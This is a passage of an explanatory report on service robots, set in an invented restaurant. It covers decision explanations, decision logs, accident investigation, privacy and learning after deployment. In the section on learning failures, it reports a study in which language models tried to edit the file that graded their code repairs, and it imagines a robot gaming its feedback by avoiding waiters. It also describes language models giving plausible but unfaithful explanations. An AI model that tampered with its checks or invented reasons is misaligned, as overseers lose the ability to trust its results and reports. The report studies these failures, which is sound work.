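A programmer would have to settle two details. The paper's text includes the smaller plan's own conditions in step 1, but its formula takes conditions only from the larger plans. Under the formula, the robot would leave out the most important fact, that nobody has checked the dish. The procedure also collects every condition it finds, so a plan inside several others could produce the long list that survey participants liked less. Wang and colleagues ran both procedures in a simulated household but didn't ask people to judge the results, so their survey supports the general approach without showing that the software follows it well.

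When a command would break a norm and also exceeds a robot's abilities, the robot should consistently mention the norm in its refusal. Zhu and Williams, of the Colorado School of Mines, reached this conclusion after studying such commands. Suppose the restaurant robot's trays are full and the next dish is an unchecked allergy meal, which it isn't allowed to carry. If the robot mentions only the full trays, the waiter will clear a space and try again.

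A robot's choice of words also affects what people think it is. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (Kopecka and Such, 2025), 180 people in Britain wrote the explanations they would expect from one of three household robots. Most of the explanations implied that the robot could perceive, want or think, especially if it looked human. However, the researchers counted even "The fridge was empty", because it implied that the robot had perceived the fridge. Few people expected a robot to mention feelings, so a robot can just say "there is a child in front of me" without claiming to be worried about the child.

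### Explaining a change of plan

A robot that can't do exactly what somebody asked may find another way to do the job. In *REX*, Lee, Praveena and Mutlu (2024) call this repair, meaning repair of the plan, not of trust. They gave 162 people one of six household stories, each in four versions. In one story, a user asks the robot to put groceries on the kitchen counter, but someone else in the household has told it to keep the counter clear because of painting. Depending on the version, the robot either does nothing or puts the groceries on the table, and it gives more or less explanation.

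| What the robot did and explained | Responses calling the action appropriate | Responses calling the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Did nothing and explained nothing | 24.6% | 13.5% |
| Found an alternative and named the type of conflict | 47.5% | 58.0% |
| Found an alternative and gave the reason for the conflict | 67.9% | 83.3% |
| Found an alternative and gave the reasons for the conflict and its choice | 76.5% | 93.2% |

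The robot took the same action in the last three rows, but people judged it more appropriate when the explanation was fuller. That's desirable when the action was sensible and people lacked a relevant fact. But a fuller explanation could also make a poor action look better than it was, so the restaurant shouldn't treat approval of an explained action as evidence that the action was right.

Even with an explanation, 65% of participants thought it inappropriate for the robot to open the back door for the dogs when it couldn't walk them. Lee and colleagues then discussed such cases with 24 people who had tried a physical robot in staged scenes, eight for each of three kinds of risk. When safety was at risk, most wanted the robot to stop and explain the problem so that they could decide what to do. When a bad solution would mean extra work, several wanted the robot to go ahead if the extra work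 would probably be small and to stop if it would be large. When the robot used private information, participants mostly wanted to set limits in advance and learn where the information had come from.

The restaurant robot can therefore take a different aisle and explain itself only if somebody asks. But if it can't reach table 12, it shouldn't leave the dish at table 11 and explain afterwards, because a guest there might eat the food.

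### Contrast and cause

A contrastive explanation says why the robot did one thing rather than another that the person expected. When a guest asks why the robot came round by the terrace, she probably means "instead of straight down the middle". Only 28% of the "why" questions in the household collection named the alternative, but Wachowiak and colleagues note that people expect a contrast even when they don't name one. When the alternative is unstated, the robot has to infer it from the situation. The lists of expected actions in Wang and colleagues' first procedure could help, since they record what people thought would happen instead.

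Answering such a question requires causal reasoning as well as good records. In *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026) apply to robots the three levels of causal reasoning described by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and his co-author Dana Mackenzie: seeing, doing and imagining.

| Question | What the software needs | What the restaurant robot could say |
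|---|---|---|
| What is? | A link between sensor readings and what is probably there | "There is probably a child in the aisle ahead." |
| What if? | A forecast of what will follow from an action | "If I drive on now, I may hit the child." |
| Why this instead of that? | A way to work out what would have happened if one fact had been different | "I came by the terrace instead of the middle aisle because a child was standing there." |

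Confusing the first two levels can produce a false explanation from accurate data. Suppose the robot makes 100 trips when the restaurant is crowded and 100 when it is quiet. Whichever route it takes, 40% of the crowded trips and 10% of the quiet ones are late. It uses the terrace for 80 of the crowded trips and 20 of the quiet ones, and goes down the middle for the rest. As a result, 34 of its 100 terrace trips are late (32 crowded and two quiet), but only 16 of its 100 trips down the middle are late (eight crowded and eight quiet).

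The crowd caused both the choice of route and the delay, so a robot that relied on this pattern would be wrong to tell a guest that her food was late because it had come by the terrace. The route made no difference, since 50 of the 200 trips would have been late whether the robot had always used the terrace or always used the middle aisle. Of the trips on which the robot happened to use the terrace, 34% were late, or P(late | terrace). If somebody had made it use the terrace every time, 25% would have been late, or P(late | do(terrace)).

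For the third level, the software has to start from what happened, change one fact and work out what the robot would have done. Love, Andriella and Alenyà, in *What Would I Do If...?*, built a system that generates these explanations automatically and in real time, and demonstrated it in an experiment outside controlled conditions. The restaurant robot doesn't need such a system for every delivery, but it does need one, or an engineer who can do the same work, when somebody disputes why it drove where it did.

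### When a convincing explanation is false

An explanation can be clear, short and welcome without giving the real cause. In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) recorded people explaining their moves aloud while they played Frogger, a video game in which a frog has to cross roads and rivers. They then trained a neural network to produce similar sentences for the moves of a game-playing program. The researchers describe these sentences as what a person might say in the same situation, and acknowledge that they don't necessarily reveal how the program decided. The method gives up some accuracy, but it is quick and non-experts can follow the results.

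One version of the sentence generator received only the area around the frog, which was enough for the program to play well. Another received the whole screen, so it could mention a distant log that had played no part in the move. Given a suitable context, participants preferred the second version's explanations, which were more detailed. This preference shows only that participants found the explanations satisfying, which doesn't make them true.

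The noughts-and-crosses robots had a similar weakness. A neural network chose their moves, and a separate program justified each move with one of 12 human-written rules. An explanation such as "I have blocked my opponent here" may correctly describe what a move achieved without being the reason the network chose it.

Wang and colleagues' method is safer in this respect because its explanation uses the conditions that the software checked when it chose the plan. Those conditions may still be wrong. If the scanner mistakes a bag for a child, the robot will say that it stopped for a child. The decision was mistaken, but the explanation accurately reports the reason for it, so the engineer knows where to look. A rationale that only sounds right could send her to the wrong part of the software.

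Robots that run on language models make the problem harder. Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. Such a model has no list of conditions that a programmer can read out. If somebody asks the robot why it turned left, a language model can always produce a plausible answer. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that, without relevant logs and suitable methods of explanation, the answer may be only a likely sequence of words, unconnected to what the robot did. Some systems reduce this risk by searching the robot's records for relevant entries and having the language model summarise them. That ties the answer to real events, but a record of a left turn doesn't include the reason for it unless the software stored one.

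There seems to be little evidence from 2025 and 2026 on how often robots' stated reasons match their actions. Wachowiak and colleagues collected people's questions, which document the need for truthful answers but don't measure how often robots give them. Wang and colleagues measured how useful people found explanations that the researchers had written. Marfil and colleagues argue more generally that when an opaque learned model produces a robot's behaviour, the reasons for that behaviour aren't accessible. Buyers therefore have good reason to worry about inaccurate explanations, but they don't have a reliable error rate to put in a contract.

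She can ask the manufacturer to test individual explanations instead. Suppose the robot says it took the terrace because a pushchair was blocking the middle aisle. An engineer can replay the scene in simulation 20 times without the pushchair. If the robot now takes the middle aisle almost every time, the explanation is probably right. If it still takes the terrace in 19 of the 20 replays, the pushchair made little or no difference, unless something else, such as a chair, was also blocking the aisle. The engineer should check for this, because either obstacle would have been enough to divert the robot, and removing only the pushchair would make a correct explanation look false.

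For choices that can hurt people, the restaurant should insist on fixed sentences, each tied to the condition that triggers it. A sentence that gives the real cause is more useful than a fluent guess, even if it is clumsy. LeMasurier and colleagues' robot, for example, produced lines such as "I could not pick screw because I was not able to detect screw", and one participant asked for better grammar. If the software has no recorded reason, the robot should say that it has stopped and that a member of staff is coming.

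### Explanations and blame

Even a true explanation can lead people to blame the wrong party. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) argues that explanations given after the event can draw blame away from the companies that design a system. People usually blame somebody for acting on bad reasons, so a machine that gives reasons may seem a suitable target for blame. The explanation may also suggest that the person affected could have prevented the harm. Designers decide what the explanation contains, so they can exploit both effects.

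Suppose the robot hits a guest's elbow and says, "I touched you because your chair was in the aisle." This could be true, since the robot would have missed her if the chair had been closer to the table. But it would also have missed her if the restaurant had left wider aisles or the manufacturer had set a larger safety margin. All three are causes, and the robot mentioned only the one that makes the guest responsible.

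The evidence for this argument is mixed. Lima and colleagues cite research in which people blamed AI systems for harm whether or not the systems explained themselves. Their claim that explanations add to the blame is an inference from theories of how people judge intentions and abilities. The household stories in *REX* offer some support for the other half of the argument. After a robot had to guess which drink somebody wanted, one participant wrote, "It was the user's mistake for not providing clear instructions." Another participant, after reading an explanation, decided that the robot was clearly not at fault. Explanations in that study seem to have moved blame away from the robot, and sometimes onto the user. However, Lee and colleagues weren't testing blame, and they didn't ask participants to judge the manufacturer.

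Defenders of explanation reply that without it, nobody can trace a harmful decision back to the people behind it. If the robot gives no reason for hitting the guest, she can't discover that the safety margin was too small, and the manufacturer is better protected. Lima and colleagues agree that responsible use of such systems requires explanation, but object mainly to treating an explanation added afterwards as a substitute for responsibility. They recommend asking at the outset whether a system needs such explanations, preferring software whose workings people can follow directly, and testing explanations on the people who will receive them. They also want binding regulation, because they doubt that designers will accept enough responsibility voluntarily.

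The reply is stronger than the objection as long as the explanation directs the guest to a person. A robot that only says "I can't deliver this dish" seems to be in charge. It could say instead, "The restaurant requires a waiter to check this dish first. The shift manager can help you." This gives the reason, names the organisation that made the rule and tells the guest whom to complain to. After an injury, the robot should call that manager and let people decide who was at fault, because the first cause it identifies may only be the easiest one to describe.

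## Recording decisions and investigating accidents

Suppose the restaurant's robot is carrying soup past the play corner when it bumps into a child, bruising his leg and splashing his arm. His parents ask why it didn't stop. The robot still works perfectly, and nobody can find the answer by looking at it. Answering them requires a decision log, a time-stamped record of what the robot sensed, considered, chose and did, and which software version it was using.

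### What a decision log must hold

A good log lets an outsider, who wasn't there and doesn't work for the manufacturer, reconstruct the choice. The entry for this accident might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Clock time | Friday 19:42:07.2 |
| Task | Soup to table 12, by the play corner aisle |
| Sensor summary | Object 0.9 m tall, 2.4 m ahead, moving slowly; scanner and cameras working |
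| Confidence | Chair 58%, child 37%, other 5% |
| Options considered | Stop and wait; pass on the right; turn back |
| Choice and reason | Pass on the right; the robot stops only if "child" reaches 50% |
| Movement | Commanded 0.8 m/s, bearing right; measured 0.8 m/s, bearing right |
| Software version | Manufacturer's release 4.2, with routes learned on Thursday night |
| Human interventions | None before the choice; a waiter pressed stop at 19:42:11.0 |
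| Outcome | Bump sensor triggered at 19:42:10.2 |

The button press and the bump come from later records that the software has linked to this one. An investigator can tell from the entry that the scanner detected the child, the software misclassified him as a chair, and the wheels moved as commanded. She needs the sensor summary to rule out that the robot failed to detect him, and the measured movement to rule out that the software commanded a stop but the brakes failed. Yang and colleagues list hardware auditing among the needs that have no counterpart in purely digital AI.

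The confidence scores matter because they show that the robot gave the object more than one chance in three of being a child and still drove on, since somebody had set the limit for stopping at 50%. A needless stop does far less harm than a burn, so by the calculation used earlier for allergy dishes, the robot should stop at a much lower probability. If the entry had contained only "obstacle detected, passing on the right", nobody would have known there was a limit to question.

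### From the ethical black box to recent designs

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots in 2017, modelled on the flight recorders that large aircraft have carried since 1958. According to UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*, they proposed that the law should require every robot to carry a standard device that continuously records the robot's internal state, its key decisions and samples of its sensor data. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) supported the idea but said nobody had yet worked out what the device should record, how often and over what period, or how to protect privacy.

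In 2021, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) approved IEEE 7001, a standard that sets out testable levels of transparency for different groups, including users, bystanders and accident investigators. A buyer can use it to specify how much a robot must reveal to each group, but the standard doesn't supply a format for the log.

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) drafts a format for a robot's data recorder. Each record has a date, a time and a checksum (a short code that reveals accidental damage to the data). Other fields can hold sensor readings, commanded and actual movements, camera stills, spoken or typed commands such as "Halt", and a code for the robot's decision, with a reason if there is one. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't interfere with the robot. *A Draft Open Standard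 for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022) reports that the project had already tested model recorders on two small robots, the wheeled e-puck and the animal-like MiRo.

The restaurant would have to add to this draft. The draft has no standard field for the options considered or the robot's confidence, although manufacturers can define their own. Its version field describes the robot as a whole, so it wouldn't identify the routes learned on Thursday night. The suggested recording interval for movement and short-range sensors is two seconds. In that time, the restaurant's robot travels 1.6 metres, two-thirds of its distance from the child. At five records a second, the robot would travel 16 centimetres between records.

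Later designs have focused on making logs harder to falsify and easier to understand. *Enhancing Trust in Autonomous Agents* (Fernández-Becerra et al., 2024) describes software that does both. At set intervals, the software computes a hash of the recorded data, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the data. It stores the hash on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can quietly rewrite. A second program filters out routine messages, and a language model answers questions using the relevant parts of what remains. A hash can show that nobody has changed a record since the software stored it, but it can't show that the sensors were right or restore a deleted file. It also doesn't keep the log private, which requires encryption that can need more computing power than a robot has.

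The tests used a simulated robot, hospital and blockchain. In 108 recorded runs, the robot drove to three places, sometimes meeting obstacles. The recorder lost less than 5% of the data with one hash for every 100 messages, but more than 30% on some of the busiest channels with one for every ten. Hashing more often to protect against tampering can therefore cause evidence to be lost. A log with five small records a second is far less busy and should be easier to protect.

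The researchers also collected 288 answers from the language model. Most were correct, but when an obstacle had forced the robot to give up on a destination, the model sometimes could not determine whether the trip had failed. When the researchers asked a general question about what had happened on those runs, its answers were correct less than 65% of the time. A more specific question raised this to about 75%. This was a small model from 2023, and current models would probably do better. Even so, an investigator should use such answers to find the relevant records and then read those records directly.

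*Enhancing Robot Explanation Capabilities through Vision-Language Models* (2024), a preliminary study, adds camera images to a system that explains logs in this way. Images can reveal what the log left out, but the log can distort how a model interprets them. In *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress*, Zhao and Yang (2026) showed vision-language models clips of robots that were getting further from completing a task. Adding one log line that falsely reported progress turned correct verdicts into wrong ones 10 to 35 percentage points more often than adding a neutral line did. A brief warning that the log might be wrong removed most of the effect. If the child is recorded as a chair in the restaurant's log, any person or model reviewing the video should describe what it shows before reading the log.

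### What the log costs to store

If the robot writes five one-kilobyte records a second over a 12-hour day of 43,200 seconds, the log takes up 5 × 1 × 43,200 = 216,000 kilobytes, or 216 megabytes. A year of logs takes up about 79 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. Images and raw sensor data take up far more. In the table, the still-image size comes from a sample log in the 2022 draft standard, and the laser and video figures come from the message rates and sizes that Fernández-Becerra and colleagues measured.

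| What the robot keeps | Storage for a 12-hour day |
|---|---|
| Five decision records a second | 216 megabytes |
| One camera still every ten seconds | 1.3 gigabytes |
| Every laser scan | 18 gigabytes |
| Uncompressed video from one camera | 1.15 terabytes |

The video takes up more than 5,000 times as much space as the decision log. Compressed to two megabits a second, it would still take up about 11 gigabytes a day, or 50 times as much as the log. A restaurant could afford the disks to store that, but sending all of it over a mobile network would be expensive. Logging too much can also slow the robot's software, as *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (2024) warns.

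Keeping only the minute of video around each incident saves storage. The robot's software should not be the only trigger for saving video, because it will miss the worst cases. If it mistakes a child for a chair, for example, it won't register an incident. The bump sensor and the stop button should therefore trigger a recording too, and staff should have another button for near misses.

### Logs and privacy

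Video also records everyone in the room, which can lead to lawsuits. Two proposed class actions were filed in Chicago on 9 October 2026 against Coco Robotics and Serve Robotics. According to Oberoi, in *Lawsuits accuse Chicago delivery robot companies*, customers allege that the companies' delivery robots measured their faces and hands in three dimensions as they collected their food. An Illinois law of 2008 requires companies to give written notice and get written consent before collecting such biometric data. The complaints also allege that the robots scan people they pass on the pavement, that Coco shares data with OpenAI for training AI, and that Serve licenses video and laser data to other companies.

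Both companies deny the allegations. Coco says it has collected no biometric data in Chicago. Serve says its robots need cameras and sensors to navigate safely, and that it doesn't use the data to identify anyone. The dispute with Serve may therefore depend on whether measuring a face without trying to identify the person counts as collecting biometric data. The plaintiffs want $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one. One negligent violation for each of 10,000 customers would cost a company $10 million.

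A restaurant that stores video for investigations will hold the same kind of material as in these lawsuits, though the lawsuits aren't about accident logs. Customers can give consent in an app before ordering, but a passer-by or the child in the aisle can't. The restaurant can reduce the intrusion in three main ways, each of which makes accidents harder to investigate.

| Option | What it prevents | Price |
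|---|---|---|
| Short retention: delete video after seven days unless somebody reports an incident | A large archive that someone could leak or sell | Parents who complain on the eighth day find no video |
| Blurring: obscure faces before storing the video | Casual recognition of guests | Nobody can see whether the child was looking at the robot, and the software will miss some faces |
| Sealed access: encrypt the video so that two people must unlock it together | Browsing by staff, and reuse by the manufacturer | Delay after an accident, and no evidence at all if somebody loses a key |

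Sealing the video and keeping it for no more than seven days seems best for the restaurant, unless the law requires it to be kept longer. Investigators can use the original, and anyone else who needs to see it can have a blurred copy. The contract should also forbid the manufacturer from training software on the video unless the people in it have agreed.

None of this would fully answer the Chicago complaints, which object to collecting data without consent as well as to what happened to it afterwards. Deleting a scan after a week doesn't undo the collection. The surest protection is to capture less, for example by pointing the recording camera at the floor and people's legs. That would usually show who moved where, but not whether a guest shouted a warning or reached for a plate.

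The decision log needs protection even if it contains no images. An entry showing that table 9 ordered a nut-free meal, or that staff refused someone a drink at 22:15, becomes sensitive personal information once somebody compares it with the bookings.

### Investigating an accident

Accident investigators try to find out what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. RoboTIPS, a research project led from Oxford and the University of the West of England in Bristol, staged mock robot accidents to study how a recorder could help them. Volunteers played the injured person and the witnesses, and investigators who didn't know the scenario had to work out what had happened.

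After the collision in the restaurant, staff should stop the robot, which isn't the same as cutting its power, and then help the child. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which a warehouse worker's powered exoskeleton fails as he lifts a box. The box hits his face, and the paramedic can't move his injured arm because the frame has gone stiff. The investigators recommended a fail-safe to stop the exoskeleton from freezing under load. Restaurant staff likewise need to be able to push a stopped robot away from someone by hand.

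The manager should then preserve the evidence before the robot starts its nightly learning. She needs copies of the log, the video and the exact software in use, including Thursday's learned routes. She should photograph the chairs, the spill and the robot's position before anyone tidies up.

Investigators should interview witnesses separately, and before showing them the log, so that the log doesn't influence what they remember. Witnesses can reveal causes that no sensor recorded. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes a fictional case in which an elderly woman, Rose, falls at home and her care robot fails to raise the alarm. The log shows that the robot's sensors were producing faulty data. The investigators learn the likely reason only when a cleaner describes her weekly routine, which includes wiping the robot with disinfectant.

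The log can also show that witnesses are mistaken. A paramedic in the same story thinks the robot was wandering aimlessly, but the log shows that it had lost its connection to the home's sensors and had repeatedly asked for help aloud. In the exoskeleton exercise, the senior manager blamed the accident on the worker's nerves after a quarrel, but every reading in the log had dropped to zero at the time, which showed that the power had failed.

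RoboTIPS staged a version of Rose's accident with a Pepper robot twice in 2022, in an April pilot, which Winfield describes, and in a full exercise in July. Both times, investigators correctly deduced the robot's part in the accident. In 2023, RoboTIPS ran an investigation into a toy robot dog whose behaviour distressed a girl. The researchers didn't act out the harm, but investigators used the log and witness accounts to find out why the dog misbehaved.

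These exercises show that investigators can use a recorder's data, but they don't show how much the data helps, because no comparison group worked without it. The researchers had also written the stories, so there was always an answer to find. Pepper followed a predefined program, so its actions were much easier to reconstruct than choices made by software that changes every night.

For a choice of that kind, an engineer should use the same sort of replay that tests the robot's explanations, this time feeding Friday's sensor data into Friday's software. If the software doesn't choose to pass on the right again, either the log is missing something or the software makes some choices at random, and she should repeat the replay many times. Once she can reproduce the choice, she can change one thing at a time:

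- With the limit for stopping lowered from 50% to 30%, the robot stops.
- With Wednesday's routes, it uses another aisle and never meets the child.
- At half the speed, it still chooses to pass on the right, but takes six seconds to reach the child instead of three.

The half-speed result is the least certain, because a replay repeats the child's recorded movements and the child might have moved differently in front of a slower robot. The engineer should also replay a week of ordinary service with the 30% limit to find out how many needless stops it would cause and whether any would block an exit.

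Winfield and colleagues' 2020 framework uses why-because analysis to organise such findings. Investigators draw a chart that links each event to its causes, including things that should have happened but didn't. They test each link by asking whether the later event would still have happened without the earlier one. In Rose's case, undamaged sensors wouldn't have been enough to raise the alarm, because the robot had also lost the connection it needed. The recommendations therefore begin with a backup connection and an automatic alert to an engineer, and end with advice to stop using disinfectant.

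Finally, after telling the parents, the restaurant should publish what happened, why, and what it will change, without naming the child or the staff. The manufacturer and other restaurants need the findings too, because other robots may be running the same software with the same 50% limit. Such reports are rare. In 2020, Winfield and colleagues knew of one case in which a shopping mall's security robot had bruised a child's leg, and they knew of it only because a national newspaper had covered it.

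Near misses should get a short report as well, because if the restaurant investigates only injuries, it will miss most of its chances to learn. Staff in England's National Health Service report more than two million safety incidents a year, of which about 2.5% cause moderate or severe harm or death.

Learning from an accident can conflict with holding people to account for it. Aviation keeps the two separate so that pilots and engineers can speak openly to safety investigators without the evidence being used to punish them. A waiter who fears for his job may not admit that he loaded an overfilled bowl of soup. The restaurant can have someone other than his manager interview him, and it can keep his answers out of his personnel file. It can't promise him complete secrecy, because a court may order it to hand over its records. It also shouldn't use the safety investigation as an excuse for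 not answering the parents.

### How investigations fail

A recorder may erase the evidence before anyone looks for it. The recorder in the 2022 draft standard overwrites its oldest records when it is full, as flight recorders do. Flight recorders hold 17 to 25 hours of data, and a car's recorder may hold as little as 30 seconds. If the restaurant's recorder held only 216 megabytes, it would erase the record of Friday's accident by the same time on Saturday, and parents who telephoned on Monday would be too late. Thirty days of records need only 6.5 gigabytes, so there is little excuse for a recorder that small. The recorder should also have a lock that prevents it from overwriting the records of an incident.

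Sometimes the recorder misses evidence. During the exoskeleton exercise, an unplanned fault kept the muscle sensor readings out of the log. Investigators were also trying to find out whether the wearer had pushed a colleague earlier that day. The remaining data showed no arm movement at the time, which suggested that he hadn't, but without the muscle readings they had low confidence in this. They recommended an alarm to warn the wearer when those sensors fail. The restaurant's robot should likewise alert staff when it stops recording, and perhaps stop carrying hot food until somebody fixes the problem.

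When clocks disagree, their records can show events in the wrong order. Suppose the restaurant's security camera shows the child stepping into the aisle at 19:42:10, nearly three seconds after the robot chose to drive on. He appears to have stepped out too late for the robot to take him into account. But if the camera's clock is four seconds fast, he was in the aisle at 19:42:06, more than a second before the robot made its choice. To help with such problems, the draft standard has separate entries for the robot's time and the recorder's time. Even so, its sample log mistakenly gives a "Run" command the same time as a "Halt" command several records earlier. The manager should synchronise all the clocks regularly and, after an accident, photograph each one next to the time on her phone.

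A log that only the manufacturer can read is the hardest failure for a restaurant to fix afterwards. Winfield and colleagues point out that Rose's family would depend entirely on the manufacturer's goodwill to learn what had gone wrong. A common log format doesn't fully solve this, because they let each manufacturer or operator choose its own decision codes. An outsider who finds code 0020 with no reason beside it needs the manufacturer's list of codes to know whether the robot was turning or stopping.

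Manufacturers have some reason for caution because detailed logs can reveal trade secrets or help someone attack the robot. This justifies giving the data to an independent expert under a confidentiality agreement, but not letting the company under investigation decide what anyone else may see. The contract should give the restaurant its own copy of the log, the list of codes, a program to read them, and the right to have an outsider present when an engineer replays a decision. Before signing, the manager can ask for the log of one ordinary delivery and check whether someone outside the company can use it to explain why the robot took its route.

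## Controlling what the robot learns after it starts work

The robot met the child by the play corner because it had learned a new route the night before. With Wednesday's routes, it would have used another aisle. No engineer had chosen the new route, and nobody at the restaurant had approved it. A restaurant that lets its robot learn has to decide what may change, who checks the changes and how to reverse a bad one.

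### How a robot learns in service

A robot learns in service by acting, receiving a signal about the result, and changing something it has stored, so that it then acts differently. The signal may be a success (an emptied tray), a correction (a waiter steering the robot away from a table), or a complaint. The invented robot's signal is travel time. If trips past the play corner took 42 seconds on Thursday and trips down the middle aisle took 50, the software will favour the route past the play corner on Friday. Travel time contains no information about children, so nothing in the signal counts against that route.

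Learning often changes the robot's policy, the function that picks an action in each situation. In many newer robots the policy is a neural network, and learning adjusts its numerical weights. Other robots leave their weights unchanged and add to a memory. *RoboDoctor* (2026) describes a system that saves lessons, each linking the reason for a decision with the method the robot tried and the effect it observed. A robot can also build a library of skills, which are short programs for particular jobs. According to *Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), NVIDIA's ASPIRE system writes such skills from records of its own attempts and keeps the ones that pass testing. This raised its success on unfamiliar multi-step tasks from 4% to 31% without human help.

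An engineer can read a saved lesson or a short program and delete it if it is wrong, but she has to judge a network's weights by what the robot does, because she can't read them in the same way. The survey *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) also separates these two kinds of learning and requires new weights to be validated before release.

A robot can learn the wrong lesson from a correction. *CRAFT* (2026) gives the example of a household robot that can put a glass of water either beside a laptop near the edge of a table or in a clear space in the middle. If somebody rejects the spot by the laptop without saying why, the robot can't tell whether to keep drinks away from laptops or from edges. Similarly, a waiter who stops the restaurant's robot beside the play corner may object to the aisle it took, its speed or the soup it was carrying. It would help if the screen prompted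 him for the reason.

### Robots on sale and robots in research

Restaurant and delivery robots on sale seem to learn much less on their own than the invented robot. A typical serving robot follows a stored map, steers round obstacles, and changes when staff edit the map or the manufacturer sends new software. Serve Robotics' pavement robots also recently became faster and more independent because of new navigation software. A company may train such software on recordings from its whole fleet, but the learning then happens at the company, which can test the result before any robot uses it. Manufacturers publish few details, so a buyer should ask whether anything in the robot, including its routes, changes between software releases.

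Robots that rewrite their own skills between shifts exist mostly in research, much of it done in simulation. Commercial software has gone further. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, describe Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests code to programmers and learns from whether they accept its suggestions. The company collects these reactions and releases a new version in cycles of one and a half to two hours. One update cut the number of suggestions by 21% and raised the acceptance rate by 28%. Updating a service robot this way would be riskier, because a programmer can dismiss a bad suggestion with one key, while a robot that spills hot soup can burn a diner.

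### What goes wrong

New training can overwrite old skills. In *When Validation Stops Learning*, Ma and Wu (2026) simulated a robot that had to push objects the right distance, and trained it on ten versions of the task, one after another. When the robot trained only on the newest version, its success on earlier ones fell by about 80 percentage points. When it also trained on saved examples from the earlier versions, its success on them did not fall. A restaurant robot that spends the summer on the terrace could likewise get worse at navigating the narrow aisle indoors, and nobody would notice until it moved back inside in October.

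A learning system can also find a way to satisfy a flawed signal without doing the job. In *Governed Individuation*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) gave two small language models faulty code to repair and repeatedly told them that their repairs were still failing. Across all tasks, in 27% and 31% of runs, the models tried to edit the file that graded them. On each model's worst task, this happened in all 12 runs. None of the edits produced a passing grade, but all of them were forbidden. If the restaurant's robot earned points when few people pressed its stop button, it could score well by keeping away from the waiters.

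The robot can also learn customers' prejudices from the same signal. Suppose guests can press a sad face on the robot's screen, and the software learns which serving order produces the fewest presses. When the robot serves a family with a disabled son first, 6% of the neighbouring guests press the sad face, compared with 3% when it serves another family first. A program that simply chooses the order with fewer presses will always serve the family with the disabled son last, even though most of the neighbours don't mind them being served first.

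Hiding personal details from the software wouldn't solve this, because if the family always needs the one table with room for a wheelchair, the table number reveals the same information. The restaurant should exclude complaints about other guests from the feedback the robot learns from, guarantee every table a minimum share of early turns, and compare waiting times by table before accepting an update. It should also remember that the robot learns nothing from guests who never complain, perhaps because they can't read the screen.

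Even harmless learning makes the robot in use different from the version that was tested. *ICAN-Deploy* (2026) identifies this as a threat to certification, operator trust and audit records. The same thing can happen without any learning on the robot if it uses a model on a supplier's computers, as some robots do, because the supplier can replace the model without changing its name. Qin's team knows of no documented robot incident of this kind.

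There are four main remedies, and a restaurant can combine them.

| Remedy | What may change in service | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the robot | Nothing | The restaurant changes around it |
| Test updates, release them in stages and keep a way back | Anything that passes | Tests miss rare harms and block some good updates |
| Fix outer limits | Anything inside the limits | Somebody may set the limits badly |
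| Require a signature to widen the limits | Behaviour freely, authority only by signature | It relies on a checker that nobody has yet built for unrestricted physical work |

### The case for and against freezing

If a robot's software is frozen before it starts work, its test results still describe the software it runs, and an investigator can be sure which version was running. Behdin and colleagues argue that this safety is partly an illusion because conditions change. The robot's own actions alter how people behave, equipment wears out, the owner's goals shift, and situations arise that training didn't cover. In their view, fixed policies "either degrade unsafely or require human intervention", and both carry risks.

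In one demonstration, a motor must swing a simulated pendulum upright while rust builds up in the joint. A controller that kept learning maintained its performance as the friction grew. Copies of the controller whose learning was frozen at different points along the way failed because they had never learned to push hard enough. On a pendulum without rust, the later frozen copies did as well as the one that kept learning.

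A serving robot can become unsafe as its parts wear if its policy stays fixed after deployment. Braking from 0.8 metres per second at 1.6 metres per second squared, the robot stops in 20 centimetres, so a policy that allows 30 centimetres is safe. If the wheels wear over several months and braking falls by half, the robot needs 40 centimetres to stop and could hit people's ankles.

However, the restaurant can deal with this without a learning robot, by measuring the stopping distance every month and replacing worn wheels. A robot that learned to brake earlier would compensate for a while, but it might also hide the wear from the mechanic. Behdin and colleagues' objection to updates that wait for human judgment is strongest in places such as other planets, where people know too little to choose the right moment for an update, and weaker in a restaurant, where people are present every night.

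Their argument also applies only where the robot receives a trustworthy signal about its performance. They acknowledge that a robot vacuum cleaner gets plenty of feedback in an instrumented factory but only sporadic feedback at home, and that a failing sensor can corrupt what a robot learns. The restaurant's robot can reliably measure travel time, but not whether it frightened a child. It therefore has a reasonable basis for learning which aisle is quick, but almost none for learning how close it may pass to people. The restaurant should freeze behaviour for which the robot lacks reliable feedback, and give the frozen version an expiry date.

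### Testing updates and going back

An update gate is a check that a learned change must pass before it may control the robot. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) measured how well such a gate catches bad updates, and what its drawbacks are, in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*. They deliberately damaged 12 updates over four training runs with a simulated two-armed robot. The gate ran the old and new versions 30 times each and accepted the new one only if its average score was no more than 10% lower.

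The gate stopped all 12 damaged updates, though the researchers had made the damage large enough that this was nearly certain. It also rejected 22.5% of the updates they hadn't damaged. Some of those rejections may have been right, because ordinary training can make a robot worse too. When the researchers let every update through, the damaged ones cut the robot's score by 14.5% on average.

Rollback means returning to an earlier version when a new one does badly. In another set of runs, the software accepted every update but restored the previous version if the score fell more than 15% below its recent level. This caught nine of the 12 damaged updates and never reversed an undamaged one. The three misses were all in one run, where the score never fell by more than 15%. Rollback can't replace a gate, because it acts only after the robot has used the bad version and can't undo any harm already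 done, such as a burn.

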